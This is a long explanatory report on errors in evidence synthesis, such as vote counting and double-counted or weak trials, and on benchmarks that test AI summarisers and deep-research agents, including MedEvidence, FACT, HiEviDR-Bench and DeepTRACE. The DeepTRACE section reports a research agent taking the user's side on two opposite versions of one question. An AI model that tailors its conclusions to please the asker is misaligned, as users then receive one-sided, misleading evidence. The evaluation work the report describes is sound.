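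The medical results are harder to interpret. The researchers used a program called RobotReviewer to classify whether each summary reported a significant effect, then compared the classification with the p-value of the Cochrane meta-analysis. For the Cochrane authors' own summaries, the two matched only 68.6% of the time. In one case, the Cochrane authors wrote that low-quality evidence from two small trials showed that ibuprofen "appears to improve" migraine pain in children. The meta-analysis was significant, but RobotReviewer classified the sentence as reporting no significant difference.

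Only about 31% of the meta-analyses in the development data were significant, so a program that always answered "not significant" would have been right about as often as RobotReviewer. RobotReviewer did better than such a program on a measure that weights both answers equally, but it still performed poorly.

By this measure, GPT-4's summaries matched the meta-analysis 64% of the time. The researchers then took 139 reviews with conflicting trials and removed enough trials to reverse the significance of the pooled result. GPT-4 matched the new result 53% of the time. The program that read the summaries was so unreliable that neither figure shows much about how well GPT-4 combined the trials. The film results are better evidence that models respond too little to a change in the mix of sources.

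### Generating several summaries and choosing one

DeYoung and colleagues also tried a remedy that doesn't change the summariser. The model writes five different summaries, and a separate program estimates what the overall verdict should be. The system then keeps the summary closest to that estimate. If none is close enough, it can abstain, which may be better than giving a doctor a misleading summary.

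For films, the program classified each review as positive or negative and calculated the share of positive ones. This helped the small models considerably, raising T5-Small's R², for example, from 0.441 to 0.692. GPT-4's R² rose only from 0.808 to 0.814. Choosing among GPT-4's five summaries with the website's actual score would have raised it to 0.914, so the five often included a better summary than the one the system chose.

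For the Cochrane reviews, RobotReviewer classified each trial by whether it had found a significant effect, and the majority classification became the expected verdict. The system using GPT-4 abstained in 45% of cases, but the summaries it kept were right no more often than before (64%). Even when the researchers used the meta-analysis's actual result to choose among the summaries, the system abstained in 41% of cases because RobotReviewer detected the right verdict in none of the five summaries.

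The majority rule has the same fault as Hanushek's tallies. In the earlier example of five small trials, it would set the expected verdict to "no significant effect" and keep a summary that said so. If all five summaries correctly reported a benefit, the system would abstain. Checking a summary against a calculated result is sound, but the calculation has to be suitable.

Later systems calculate a proper average. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a set of AI agents that search for studies, extract their data, compute effect sizes and run a random-effects meta-analysis. Users can inspect each step, including the reasons for excluding a study. In *Eligibility-Aware Evidence Synthesis* (2026), a language model helps select the trials and ordinary software pools their results. The system also gives more weight to trials whose patients resemble those in the question.

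Leaving the arithmetic to software removes the temptation to count significant results. It doesn't solve the problems in the ondansetron and ivermectin reviews, where the arithmetic was correct but some trials appeared twice or were unreliable. The system must also extract the right numbers and eligibility criteria from papers that often report them inconsistently.

### MedEvidence

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedEvidence, a benchmark of 284 multiple-choice questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. The multiple-choice format avoids the problem of interpreting free text. Each question is about whether an outcome is higher or lower with one treatment than with another, and the possible answers are "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data".

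The model receives the studies behind the reviewers' answer. When the reviewers had run a meta-analysis, the benchmark includes the question only if studies with usable figures carried at least 75% of the weight. The evaluation covered 24 models, each instructed to explain its reasoning before choosing an answer.

DeepSeek V3 scored highest, with 62.4% (interval 56.4% to 68.5%), followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. Larger models did better up to about 70 billion parameters, but gains beyond that were small. Models with extra medical training did no better than the general models they were based on, and often did worse. There were 53 questions that no model got right.

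The models did worst on questions where the reviewers' answer was "uncertain effect", which the models rarely gave as an answer. They did best when the reviewers' answer was "higher" or "lower". The table shows some of the questions that the researchers examined in detail.

| Question | Papers supplied | Cochrane reviewers | DeepSeek V3 | Models correct, of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infections among school contacts of COVID-19 cases, daily testing compared with isolation | 1 | Uncertain | No difference | 0 |
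| Fatigue with methylphenidate compared with placebo | 1 | No difference | Lower | 0 |
| Bowel disease in newborns under two ways of monitoring feeding | 1 | Uncertain | Uncertain | 1 |
| Wound infections after breast cancer surgery, antibiotics compared with placebo | 7 | Lower | Lower | 2 |
| Stroke prevention, closing a hole in the heart compared with drugs | 3 | No difference | Uncertain | 16 |

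In the school trial, DeepSeek V3 correctly reported an infection rate ratio of 0.96 with an interval from 0.75 to 1.22. It concluded there was no difference, but the reviewers considered the interval too wide and noted that many test results were missing. The model had the full article, so it could have found the same problems. Its figures also covered only infections with symptoms, although the question was about all infections.

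The methylphenidate trial found that fatigue fell significantly in patients taking the drug and not significantly in those taking a placebo. DeepSeek V3 repeated both findings and concluded that the drug reduced fatigue. But two changes can be nearly the same size even if only one is statistically significant. The Cochrane reviewers compared the two groups' improvements directly and found no difference. The model's account of the trial would pass a citation check because it matches the abstract.

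Polzak and colleagues then prompted the models to read more critically by summarising each study's design and patients, grading the evidence using a table, and answering from their summaries. Accuracy rose for the five models that had done worst, but fell for several of the best, by nearly 20% for DeepSeek V3. Models still did much better when the evidence was strong.

This experiment doesn't show that grading evidence is useless, and a better prompt might have worked. The table ranked studies mainly by type, so it did little to help distinguish a well-run randomised trial from a poor one. The model also answered from its own summaries, which may have omitted details it needed.

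### Did the models count votes?

Polzak and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3 gave the reviewers' answer 92.45% of the time when every source on its own supported it, and 41.21% of the time when none did. This is consistent with a model that reads each paper's conclusion and goes with the majority. So is the question about antibiotics, where DeepSeek V3 described two trials with significantly fewer infections and three without a significant difference. Counting those trials would have favoured "no difference", but the reviewers found fewer infections with antibiotics. Of the 24 models, 22 got the question wrong.

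But the pattern has other explanations. A source counted as agreeing with the reviewers if DeepSeek V3 gave their answer when it had only that paper. A model that gives the right answer from each of two papers will probably give it again from both together. For a question with only one paper, the measure amounts to asking the same model nearly the same question twice. Such small sets are typical. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 2.18 trials per question, with one to three trials for 86% of the questions.

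The 41% is evidence against pure vote counting, because a model that only counted votes should almost never have chosen the reviewers' answer when no source pointed to it. DeepSeek V3 may have combined some of the results sensibly, or answered "uncertain" because the papers conflicted. It may also have reproduced the Cochrane review's answer from its training data.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, Wang and Chen (2025) asked GPT-5 questions based on Cochrane abstracts without showing it any studies. It had to answer "yes", "no" or "not enough evidence", and it got 67.8% right. Accuracy rose from 59.1% for reviews with fewer than 10 citations to 79.1% for those with more than 100, as one would expect if GPT-5 knew the famous reviews better. The 67.8% isn't comparable with the 62.4% on MedEvidence, because the questions and options differ.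 But the MedEvidence questions came from reviews published between 2014 and 2024, so the models could have known some of those answers too.

No model reached 60% on questions with a single source, where vote counting is impossible, so models must have made many mistakes in reading or judging individual papers. Missing information may explain some of these mistakes, because the benchmark supplied the full text of only 114 of its 329 articles and abstracts for the rest. Abstracts seldom report how many patients dropped out or whether the assessors knew who was getting the drug. The best models usually did better with full texts, and DeepSeek R1 gained 4.8 percentage points.

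The benchmark's answer key also conflates "no difference" with "no significant difference". It uses "no difference" whenever Cochrane reviewers wrote either phrase, but as Altman and Bland warned, these are different claims. In the question on strokes, two of the three trials found no significant benefit from closing the hole. The third narrowly missed significance in its main analysis (p = 0.08) but found fewer strokes in two secondary analyses. "Uncertain" is a defensible answer, but the benchmark marked it wrong. The models often confused "uncertain" with "no difference", and the answer key may have caused some of these apparent errors.

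Reviewers can be wrong, so even a perfect record of what they wrote could contain errors. In the ivermectin reviews, for example, two teams rated the same trial's risk of bias differently. Polzak and colleagues did not have a second group of experts answer the questions, so it's unclear how far above 62.4% a careful human would score.

The link between accuracy and the certainty of the evidence has a similar weakness. Most questions with the answer "uncertain effect" come from reviews with weak evidence. If models avoid that answer for any reason, they will do worse on weak evidence even if they judge study quality well. The examples show models ignoring serious flaws, but the overall trend can't show how often this happens.

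A more direct test of vote counting would use questions for which the count and the weighted average give different answers, and check which answer the model chose. People would also need to record what each trial found, so that the test did not rely on the model's own reading to determine which sources agreed.

### Trials of heroin and toasters

Mo and colleagues used MedEvidence to test how models react when the evidence is absurd. For 203 questions with a clear answer, they replaced the treatment throughout the trial reports but left the reported results unchanged. The replacement was a made-up word, another medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a dangerous substance such as heroin or mustard gas.

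The nine models mostly gave the answer that the altered trials supported. They answered "uncertain" more often without the trial reports, so they could partly detect that the treatments were implausible. An instruction to be sceptical helped a little, but even then, replacing the real treatment raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average for every model. When given a trial of SIM cards, one model suggested that the term might refer to a flat, possibly absorbable material.

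The researchers also examined the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. They trained a simple classifier to tell real treatments from everyday objects and applied it each time the word "toaster" appeared in an altered trial. After about six mentions, the classifier consistently identified the toaster as a treatment. This didn't happen when the word appeared in random sentences from other trials.

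Whether the models were wrong is debatable. Every question was about what the supplied studies showed, so a model that followed them was doing what it had been told. Mo and colleagues don't say how models should respond in every case. For a made-up word, following the trials is probably right, since it could be the name of a new drug. But a human reviewer who read that heroin had improved an outcome would at least question the report. Fabricated trials usually test something more plausible, as Elgazzar's did, so common sense would help a model even less in spotting them.

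Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, found much the same with reversed evidence. They gave models the abstracts behind 81 published meta-analyses, and other models scored the resulting conclusions from 0 to 5 against the published ones. With the correct abstracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average, 3.16, compared with 2.90 when it worked from memory. When the researchers reversed the factual claims in every abstract, each model's average fell to about 1. This shows that the models did not detect or correct the reversal. It is not evidence of poor synthesis, since combining reversed findings correctly should give a reversed conclusion.

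### Results for newer models

The gap between models and Cochrane reviewers has probably narrowed since 2025, but it hasn't closed. The best evidence comes from *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026), which adds questions from new Cochrane reviews every month. Its test is harder than MedEvidence because the models must find the studies themselves on the web. Filters block the Cochrane review that contains the answer and anything published after it.

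A grading model splits each answer into facts. Precision is the share of these facts that the Cochrane review supports, with a penalty for contradictions. Recall is the share of facts in the reviewers' conclusion that the answer covers. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low. The first row below comes from the original test of 268 reviews, and the other rows come from a September 2026 test of up to 185 newer reviews.

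| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research, the best in the original test | 0.337 | 0.441 | 0.342 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0.411 | 0.440 | 0.450 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 0.324 | 0.284 | 0.463 |
| claude-opus-5.5 | 0.312 | 0.264 | 0.481 |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 0.299 | 0.300 | 0.372 |

The improvement from 0.337 to 0.411 is approximate, because the two tests used different sets of reviews. The ranking depends on how much a model writes. Claude-opus-5.5 covered more of the reviewers' conclusions than any other model in the September test, but had the lowest precision.

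A model's precision can be low without most of its facts being false. When GPT-5.1 answered without web access, the Cochrane reviews supported 37% of its facts, contradicted 4% and did not confirm the rest. Some of the unconfirmed facts may well be true. Even so, 45% to 84% of answers in the original test, depending on the system, contained at least one fact that contradicted the review.

Jung and colleagues submitted the Cochrane reviews' own conclusions as answers and got an F1 of 0.95. This shows that the grading works, but 0.95 is not a realistic target, because a second team of experts would not choose the same facts and wording. Even when o3-deep-research could read the Cochrane reviews, it scored only 0.508.

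The agents' logs are more informative about synthesis. Jung and colleagues examined 20 of them. In 18, the agent made an error in drawing its conclusion, such as overstating the certainty of very uncertain evidence. In six, it made a mistake in finding or selecting sources. Twenty logs are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that better searching alone would not make these agents perform nearly as well as the reviewers.

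There is some evidence that models can judge individual papers well. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested them on research about microbes and cancer. GPT-5's ratings of the papers' reliability were close to those of experts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro also understood the papers well but tended to rate them more favourably. These results are more encouraging than those from MedEvidence, perhaps because the models were newer or were asked directly for an appraisal. But a model that rates a trial as unreliable may still give it full weight in the verdict, just as GPT-5.5 recognised related papers in one task and counted them as independent in another.

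## AI research reports: what their citation scores leave out

Deep research agents search the web, read what they find and write a report with citations. Users often ask them questions that no Cochrane review has answered, so researchers usually don't have an expert conclusion to compare the reports with, as they had for MedEvidence. They mostly score the citations and the general quality of the report. Some newer tests also cover the steps between the sources and the conclusion.

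### FACT and the share of supported citations

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, introduced a widely used test of these agents, with 100 research tasks that specialists wrote in 22 fields. Its citation measure is called FACT. A language model extracts every statement that has a citation and pairs it with the link. If several statements cite one page for the same fact, the model keeps only one pair. Software then fetches each page, and the model judges whether the text supports the statement. The score for a task is:

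citation accuracy = supported pairs / all pairs

A report without any pairs scores 0, and an agent's overall score is its average across the tasks. FACT also gives the average number of supported pairs per report. The model's judgements seem reliable, since in a sample of 100 pairs they matched people's judgements on 96% of the pairs that people considered supported and 92% of the others.

The table shows four of the 16 systems that Du and colleagues tested in spring 2025. The last column comes from RACE, a separate measure of report quality.

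| System | Citation accuracy | Supported pairs per report | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search | 94.0% | 9.8 | 28.5 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 | 48.9 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 | 47.0 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest citation accuracy of all 16 systems and the lowest report quality.

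The FACT formula has no term that scores the verdict. It leaves out a concluding sentence that has no citation and gives one with a citation the same weight as any other pair, as in FActScore. Gemini's reports had roughly 137 pairs each, so a wrong verdict with one citation would have lowered a report's score by less than one percentage point.

FACT can even favour the report with the wrong conclusion because, as described earlier, it compares a verdict with one source at a time. In the example of five small trials, both reports would score 5/5 if their verdicts had no citations. If each verdict cited all five trials, the pooling report could fall to 5/10 while the counting report scored 10/10. The pooling report would then score higher if it left its correct conclusion uncited.

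RACE does not fill this gap. It uses a model to compare each report with a reference report on comprehensiveness, depth, readability and how well it follows the instructions, and a score of 50 means the two are equally good. The model might mark down a badly argued conclusion under depth, but the reference reports came from Gemini's own research agent, so they are not a reliable guide to the right conclusion. When experts compared pairs of reports, RACE agreed with their preferences 71% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other. It therefore seems to measure what expert readers like, which may include a confident but mistaken conclusion.

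### HiEviDR-Bench and the steps to a conclusion

*HiEviDR-Bench* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also scores the intermediate steps. Each of its 2,000 questions comes with an evidence graph, whose arrows lead from evidence to intermediate claims and from those claims to one conclusion. One question is why a language model called GenDiE does well on two tests and how its reliability could improve further. The evidence includes a table of test results, a description of how the model scores its own sentences, and a passage about systems that check answers before users see them.

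A language model built the graphs from Wikipedia articles and research papers. Automatic filters reduced 30,000 candidate questions to 3,407, and human reviewers checked these before the researchers selected the final 2,000.

A report can earn up to 20 points on each of five scores. For three of them, it must first pass a gate:

| Score | What it measures | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Focus, coverage, depth and other general qualities | None |
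| Traceability | Finding and citing the key evidence, leaving out irrelevant evidence | None |
| Citation | How accurately the report uses the key evidence it cites | The report cites relevant evidence |
| Claim | Quality of the intermediate claims | The cited evidence adequately supports the claim |
| Answer | Accuracy, completeness and other qualities of the conclusion | All required claims have support |

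A report that fails one gate gets no points for that stage or any later one.

The researchers tested 16 models, each with a single search and with several rounds of searching. GPT-5.6-sol, which had the second-highest total when it could search repeatedly, averaged 19.5 points for the report, 8.0 for traceability, 6.2 for citations, 4.5 for claims and 2.0 for the answer. Across models and settings, only 3.8% to 11.5% of cases passed the answer gate.

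A report gets no credit for its conclusion if a citation or an intermediate claim fails, and both kinds of failure occurred. If a graph requires four claims and the report supports only three, the answer score is 0 even if the conclusion is correct. The result therefore does not isolate synthesis errors or show that about nine in ten conclusions were wrong.

The conclusions that reached the last stage seem to have been good. No system passed the answer gate in more than 11.5% of cases, so GPT-5.6-sol's average of 2.0 implies that it earned, on average, at least 17 of the 20 points when it passed. Those were probably the easier questions. According to Sun and colleagues, the main difficulties come earlier, in identifying the key evidence and building claims from it. Building a claim from several pieces of evidence also requires some synthesis, so some of the earlier failures may be synthesis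 errors, but the gates do not show how many.

The graph can also be too narrow a standard. The Wikipedia collection contains 30 million passages, but a report gets no credit for supporting its conclusion with a suitable passage outside the graph. The arrows also have only one meaning, "supports". A graph of the five small trials would have five identical arrows, which wouldn't show how much each trial should count or how to treat a trial that disagreed. The benchmark tests whether a model can connect compatible facts, which is only part of what a systematic reviewer does.

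### Tracing errors to an agent

Many research systems consist of several agents, each running a language model. In Nvidia's AI-Q, for example, searchers summarise web pages, researchers write notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors in the final reports of AI-Q and two other open-source systems back through these stages.

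The search began with sentences that needed a citation but were not adequately supported by one. For each sentence, a language model checked whether the orchestrator's inputs supported it and whether the orchestrator had carried over the right citations. If the orchestrator had made a mistake, the search ended there. Otherwise, the model repeated the check on the agent that had supplied the information.

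These errors are unsupported sentences, not wrong verdicts. In AI-Q, the researchers attributed 84.7% of them (200 of about 236) to the orchestrator. The shares in the other two systems were 52.6% and 100%. About 30% of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors were statements that its inputs did not support. In the rest, the inputs contained the information, but the citations were missing or incomplete, or the notes themselves had no citations.

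The method also tends to attribute errors to the orchestrator, because it starts there and stops at the first mistake. If a researcher invented a fact and the orchestrator then dropped the citation for it, the method would attribute the error only to the orchestrator. When Hirsch and colleagues sampled sentences from each agent separately, they found mistakes in 71% of the researcher's sentences and 31% of the orchestrator's.

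This check suits conclusions better than FACT does, because the model considers passages from several sources together. However, it gathers only passages that support the sentence being checked. If the notes describe one trial that favoured a drug and five that did not, the conclusion that the drug works could pass because the check would leave out the other five trials.

This study uses citation recall, which penalises sentences that need a citation but lack one, whereas FACT ignores them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* that even measures with similar names can have different denominators. AutoSurvey, an earlier system, also reports "citation recall", but counts only sentences that have citations.

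A system can score well for report quality even when its citations are very poor. TrajectoryKit, the weakest of the three systems, had a citation recall of 7.1%, and its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source. Its report quality score (RACE) was still competitive with that of MS-Agent, whose recall was 28.5%. AI-Q's recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6% after an instruction not to use information without citations was added, while its RACE score stayed at 52.6. The gain in recall is uncertain because each recall figure has a standard error of more than three points.

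### One-sided answers and neglected conflicts

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for one-sided answers, a problem closer to synthesis. They gave AI search and research systems 168 questions on controversial subjects and had a language model label each statement in the answers as supporting, opposing or neutral towards the view the question implied. They counted an answer as one-sided if it had no statements supporting that view or none opposing it. The table shows results for four research agents as of August 2025.

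| System | One-sided answers | One-sided and very confident | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 79.1% |
| You.com Deep Research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 58.0% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0% | 62.1% |

GPT-5 had the most accurate citations of the four, but more than half its answers presented only one side.

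A one-sided answer may be correct, because the evidence on some questions strongly favours one side. But an answer with twenty statements for a view and one against it would count as balanced. The wording of the questions also encouraged one-sided answers. One was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and an agent that does as asked will list reasons why it can't.

In one example, GPT-5 Deep Research answered two opposite versions of the same question and took the user's side both times. Two people could therefore get reports with opposite conclusions, each with accurate citations. At least one of those reports would be based on poorly selected evidence.

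Another DeepTRACE measure counts a source as necessary only if it belongs to the smallest set of sources that supports every supported statement. This rule is sensible for citations but can be wrong for synthesis. If five trials support the same sentence, four of them count as unnecessary, although a meta-analysis would need all five.

In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran two research agents on DeepResearch Bench and had GPT-5 review the full record of each agent's work for errors. One category of error was ignoring disagreement between sources or relying too heavily on one source. GPT-5 found this error in 10 of 100 cases for Open Deep Research and 23 of 100 for Step Deep Research.

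In 27 of those 33 cases, the report also contained claims that the retrieved evidence did not support. A citation check might therefore have given readers reason to distrust most of these reports, though it could not have revealed the neglected conflict. The counts are rough because they depend on one model's judgement. A report can also neglect a conflict and still reach the right conclusion.

### Records of how an agent weighed the evidence

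One proposed remedy is to make agents record how they combine evidence. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) calls for each report to come with a graph of its sources, reasoning steps and claims. Unlike the arrows in HiEviDR-Bench, the links can mean "contradicts" as well as "supports", and can include a number for the strength of support. The graph would also show how the agent resolved each conflict.

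They propose measuring the share of claims that a reader can trace to sources, the share of citations that support their claims, and the average time an expert needs to verify a claim. A fourth measure, contradiction transparency, deals with conflicts:

contradiction transparency = conflicts the report discloses / all conflicts between its sources

In one example, an agent reads four sources about whether language models answer more accurately when they can look up documents. The agent scores 0 if it merges the sources without mentioning two contradictions, and 1 if it discloses the contradictions.

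Such a record would let readers check part of the synthesis, which they can't do with an ordinary list of citations. If an agent had written "three trials found no significant effect and two did, so the treatment does not work", a reader could recognise this as vote counting. A record of the 2021 ivermectin reviews could have shown how much their conclusions relied on trials at high risk of bias.

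A high score would not mean that the agent had weighed the evidence well, because an agent that settled every conflict by majority vote could score as high as one that ran a proper meta-analysis. The counting report reaches the wrong verdict on the five small trials, but the measure would not detect this error because the trials do not conflict. The agent's explanation may also be a justification written afterwards rather than a description of how it reached its conclusion.

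The records would take work to produce, because an agent has to compare its sources in pairs to find every conflict. In the DeepTRACE test, GPT-5 Deep Research listed about 18 sources per answer, or 153 pairs, and You.com's agent listed about 57, or 1,596 pairs. Each pair may need several comparisons if the sources discuss more than one outcome.

Checking the records would take time too. In Hirsch and colleagues' study, people needed about ten minutes to compare one sentence with an agent's inputs and classify any error. GPT-5 Deep Research's answers averaged 142 statements, so checking one average answer at that rate would take about 24 hours. A good record should shorten this considerably, and Rasheed and colleagues want verifying a report to take much less effort than producing it.

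They expect critics to object that the graphs cost too much and that checking claims during writing slows the agent down. On cost, they reply that automated checks of a graph take milliseconds per claim, and that other AI agents have become cheaper to run when they store information in graphs. But checking a finished graph is easier than building one, because the model that builds it must decide whether two studies really disagree or merely measured different things.

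### The Consensus Meter

Consensus, an AI search engine for academic papers, summarizes evidence in a much simpler form. When someone asks a yes/no question, such as "Does caffeine improve memory?", it shows a written summary and a chart called the Consensus Meter. According to William & Mary Libraries, Consensus ranks the top 20 papers for a search and labels individual papers "yes", "no", "mixed" or "possibly". The meter shows the share of papers with each label.

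SMU Libraries, at Singapore Management University, describe the result for the question of whether chess training improves children's academic performance:

| Label | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 7 | 41% |
| Possibly | 2 | 12% |
| Mixed | 4 | 24% |
| No | 4 | 24% |

The shares are simply the number of papers divided by 17, so each paper has one vote, regardless of its size or quality.

Consensus does provide information about quality. For each label, it shows how recent the papers are on average, how often they are cited, how highly their journals rank and how many are randomised trials. In another search, Consensus labelled 16 papers "yes", but only three were randomised trials. Citation counts, recency and journal impact also affect which papers rank highly, according to UBC Wiki, a University of British Columbia site.

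A paper's publication date, citation count and journal are weak substitutes for a risk-of-bias assessment. A recent, widely cited paper in a good journal can still describe a badly run trial, and Hill's ivermectin review shows the same problem for meta-analyses. The number of randomised trials is more useful, but Tay warns in *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus* that a language model assigns the study types and can get them wrong. None of this information changes the 41% in the chess example.

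The meter therefore has the same main faults as Hanushek's tallies. The search results can also include both a meta-analysis and some of the trials in it. The meter would then give the meta-analysis one vote, the same as each trial, and count those trials' patients twice.

Even the cruder method that Cochrane accepts as a last resort, counting only the direction of each result, would find little evidence in the chess papers that training works. If "yes" and "no" reflected only direction, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as seven to four about 55% of the time. The labels may not reflect direction, and this calculation leaves out the six "mixed" and "possibly" papers, but 41% "yes" clearly doesn't mean a 41% chance that chess training works.

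The meter is more useful for quickly showing that papers disagree, and its labels help readers find the papers on each side. Tay discusses the feature under the heading "Reading the Room or Miscounting Votes?", but the total can mislead even if the meter counts every vote correctly.

A TMC Library guide, which links to a blog post by the company behind Consensus, lists three common kinds of AI error: invented sources, wrong facts and misread sources. It says that only misreading is possible in Consensus, because the system summarises real papers. All three errors concern individual facts or sources, and the list omits mistakes in combining papers that were read correctly.

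## What the cases share and which checks expose the error

A list of errors that covers only single facts and single sources would miss every case in this table.

| Case | What was accurate | What went wrong in the synthesis | What changed in the verdict | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School spending | The sign and significance of nearly all estimates | Hanushek counted significant results | Whether money seems to help at all | Comparing the count with chance, and pooling effect sizes |
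| Class size | Most of the estimates | Each estimate got one vote, even when 24 came from one paper | Certainty: "no relationship" lost much of its support | Giving each study one vote |
| Rosiglitazone | The heart attack counts | Adding up patients across trials | Direction | Comparing the groups within each trial |
| Ondansetron | The results in each report | Counting some trials two or more times | Size, with too narrow an interval | Tracing reports back to trials |
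| Ivermectin | What the trial reports stated, although one report was apparently false | Weak trials got full weight | A large benefit disappeared | Removing trials by risk of bias, and examining patient records |
| Spin in cancer abstracts | The figures | Authors stressed favourable results | Readers' rating of the benefit | Comparing readers of the original and rewritten abstracts |
| DeepSeek V3 on methylphenidate | The change within each group | The model compared significance instead of the size of the changes | "No difference" became a benefit | Comparing the two groups directly |

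Only the rosiglitazone estimate changed direction, and the misleading version was far from statistically significant. More often, an effect vanished or a doubtful one appeared. The ondansetron error may have done the least harm, because the drug is effective by either estimate.

The cases also differ in what is needed to find the error. A statistician who knew nothing about diabetes could have corrected the rosiglitazone totals using only the counts from each trial. Finding the ondansetron duplicates required comparing patient details and writing to investigators. For ivermectin, reviewers needed to know how the investigators had run each trial, and for one trial they needed the data file.

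Spin is a problem of wording, so correcting it requires rewriting the text but no recalculation. In the class-size dispute, Krueger and Hanushek disagreed about the weights, and each had reasonable arguments. Counting significant results is not open to the same kind of dispute.

### Checks on the whole set of sources

Six checks test the synthesis directly. None of them can replace the others.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses | What it needs |
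|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the verdict from the extracted results | Vote counting, adding up patients, slips in arithmetic | Missing, duplicated or false studies | An effect size and standard error from each study |
| Change the weights | A verdict that depends on one weighting rule | Faults that all the studies share | The same figures, and the number of estimates from each study |
| Group reports by study | Duplicates and overlap | Flaws in the studies themselves | Registration numbers, patient details, sometimes replies from authors |
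| Drop one study, then all the weak ones | Dependence on one study or on poor studies | Bias in the studies that remain | Risk-of-bias ratings, ideally by people who have not seen the results |
| Shuffle the order | A program whose verdict depends on the order of its sources | Errors that are the same in every order | Several runs, some of them in the same order |
| Write a verdict from the results table before reading the author's | Spin and overconfident conclusions | Anything missing from the table | A reader with statistical training |

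It makes sense to group reports of the same trial before testing how the result changes when each study is dropped. If a trial appears three times in a review, dropping one entry leaves two copies, and the result may barely change. Dropping studies one at a time can also give false reassurance when several are bad. For example, removing only the Elgazzar trial would not have corrected the ivermectin reviews.

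Shuffling the order of the sources suits AI systems better than people, because a program can start afresh each time. Some variation between runs is random, so a tester should also repeat the same order several times and check whether shuffling produces more variation. For a human author's text, an editor can instead sort the results table by study size or risk of bias and ask whether the studies that get the most space still seem to deserve it.

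The last check in the table keeps the author's wording from influencing the reader. In *The interpretation of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, Shrier, Boivin and colleagues (2008) used a related design to measure how far meta-analysts disagree when they interpret identical data, in this case from trials of intravenous magnesium soon after a heart attack. As a check on a report, the method depends on how well the reader interprets the data. Someone who counts significant results in the five-trial table will agree with the counting report.

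### Two of the checks on the five trials

Dropping one trial at a time and changing the weights take a few minutes with a spreadsheet. For the pooling report, which concluded that the five trials together show an effect, they give these results:

| Trials and weights | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All five, inverse-variance weights | 0.27 | 0.10 to 0.43 |
| Without trial 1 | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.44 |
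| Without trial 2 | 0.27 | 0.08 to 0.45 |
| Without trial 3 | 0.25 | 0.07 to 0.43 |
| Without trial 4 | 0.29 | 0.10 to 0.48 |
| Without trial 5 | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.44 |
| All five, equal weights | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.44 |

The conclusion holds under every change. It would hold even if any two trials were removed, because the interval from the remaining three always excludes zero.

The counting report also passes both checks. Dropping any one trial leaves four nonsignificant results instead of five, and changing the weights leaves the weighted share of significant results at zero. The checks show whether a verdict depends on a particular trial or weight, but not whether the method was suitable, and a bad method can give very stable answers. To expose the error, someone has to recompute the verdict from the effect sizes, using a different method.

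### ROBIS, AMSTAR 2 and SWiM

Reviewers already have tools that cover many of these checks. *ROBIS* (Whiting, Savović and colleagues, 2016) is a tool for judging the risk of bias in a systematic review itself, rather than in the studies it includes. A review of very poor trials can get a good rating if the reviewers took the flaws into account. The assessor answers questions in four areas, including the synthesis, and then judges the review as a whole.

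The six synthesis questions cover whether:

- the synthesis included all the studies it should have
- the reviewers followed their planned analyses or explained any changes
- the method suited the studies
- the reviewers dealt with variation between results
- the findings were robust
- the reviewers dealt with biases in the studies

The guidance for *ROBIS* is strict about several of the errors in this report. It tells assessors to answer "No" to the question about method if the reviewers used vote counting or otherwise weighted all studies equally. On robustness, assessors must decide whether the findings held up when the reviewers left out single studies or those at high risk of bias, not just whether the reviewers ran these analyses. A later question concerns emphasis. If a review evaluated ten outcomes and found a significant benefit for only one, its authors should not dwell on that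 one.

One worked example in the guidance contains the same error as the rosiglitazone case. A meta-analysis, apparently the one on circumcision and HIV that textbooks use as a warning, added up events and patients across studies. The guidance calls this "a dangerous approach to meta-analysis" and rates concern about the synthesis as high.

*AMSTAR 2* (Shea, Reeves and colleagues, 2017) has 16 questions for assessing reviews of healthcare treatments. Five concern the synthesis: whether the statistical methods were appropriate, whether the reviewers tested how biased studies affected the result, whether they considered those biases in their interpretation, whether they explained variation between results, and whether they investigated publication bias. The questions on statistical methods, interpretation and publication bias are among seven that Shea and colleagues treat as critical. One critical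 flaw lowers confidence in the review to "low", and two or more to "critically low".

AMSTAR 2 is weakest for reviews that don't combine results statistically, where vote counting is most likely. Three of the five questions apply only to reviews that do, so an author who counts studies in the text may avoid them. Shea and colleagues partly cover this gap by warning about possible bias when authors pick out individual studies in a narrative summary.

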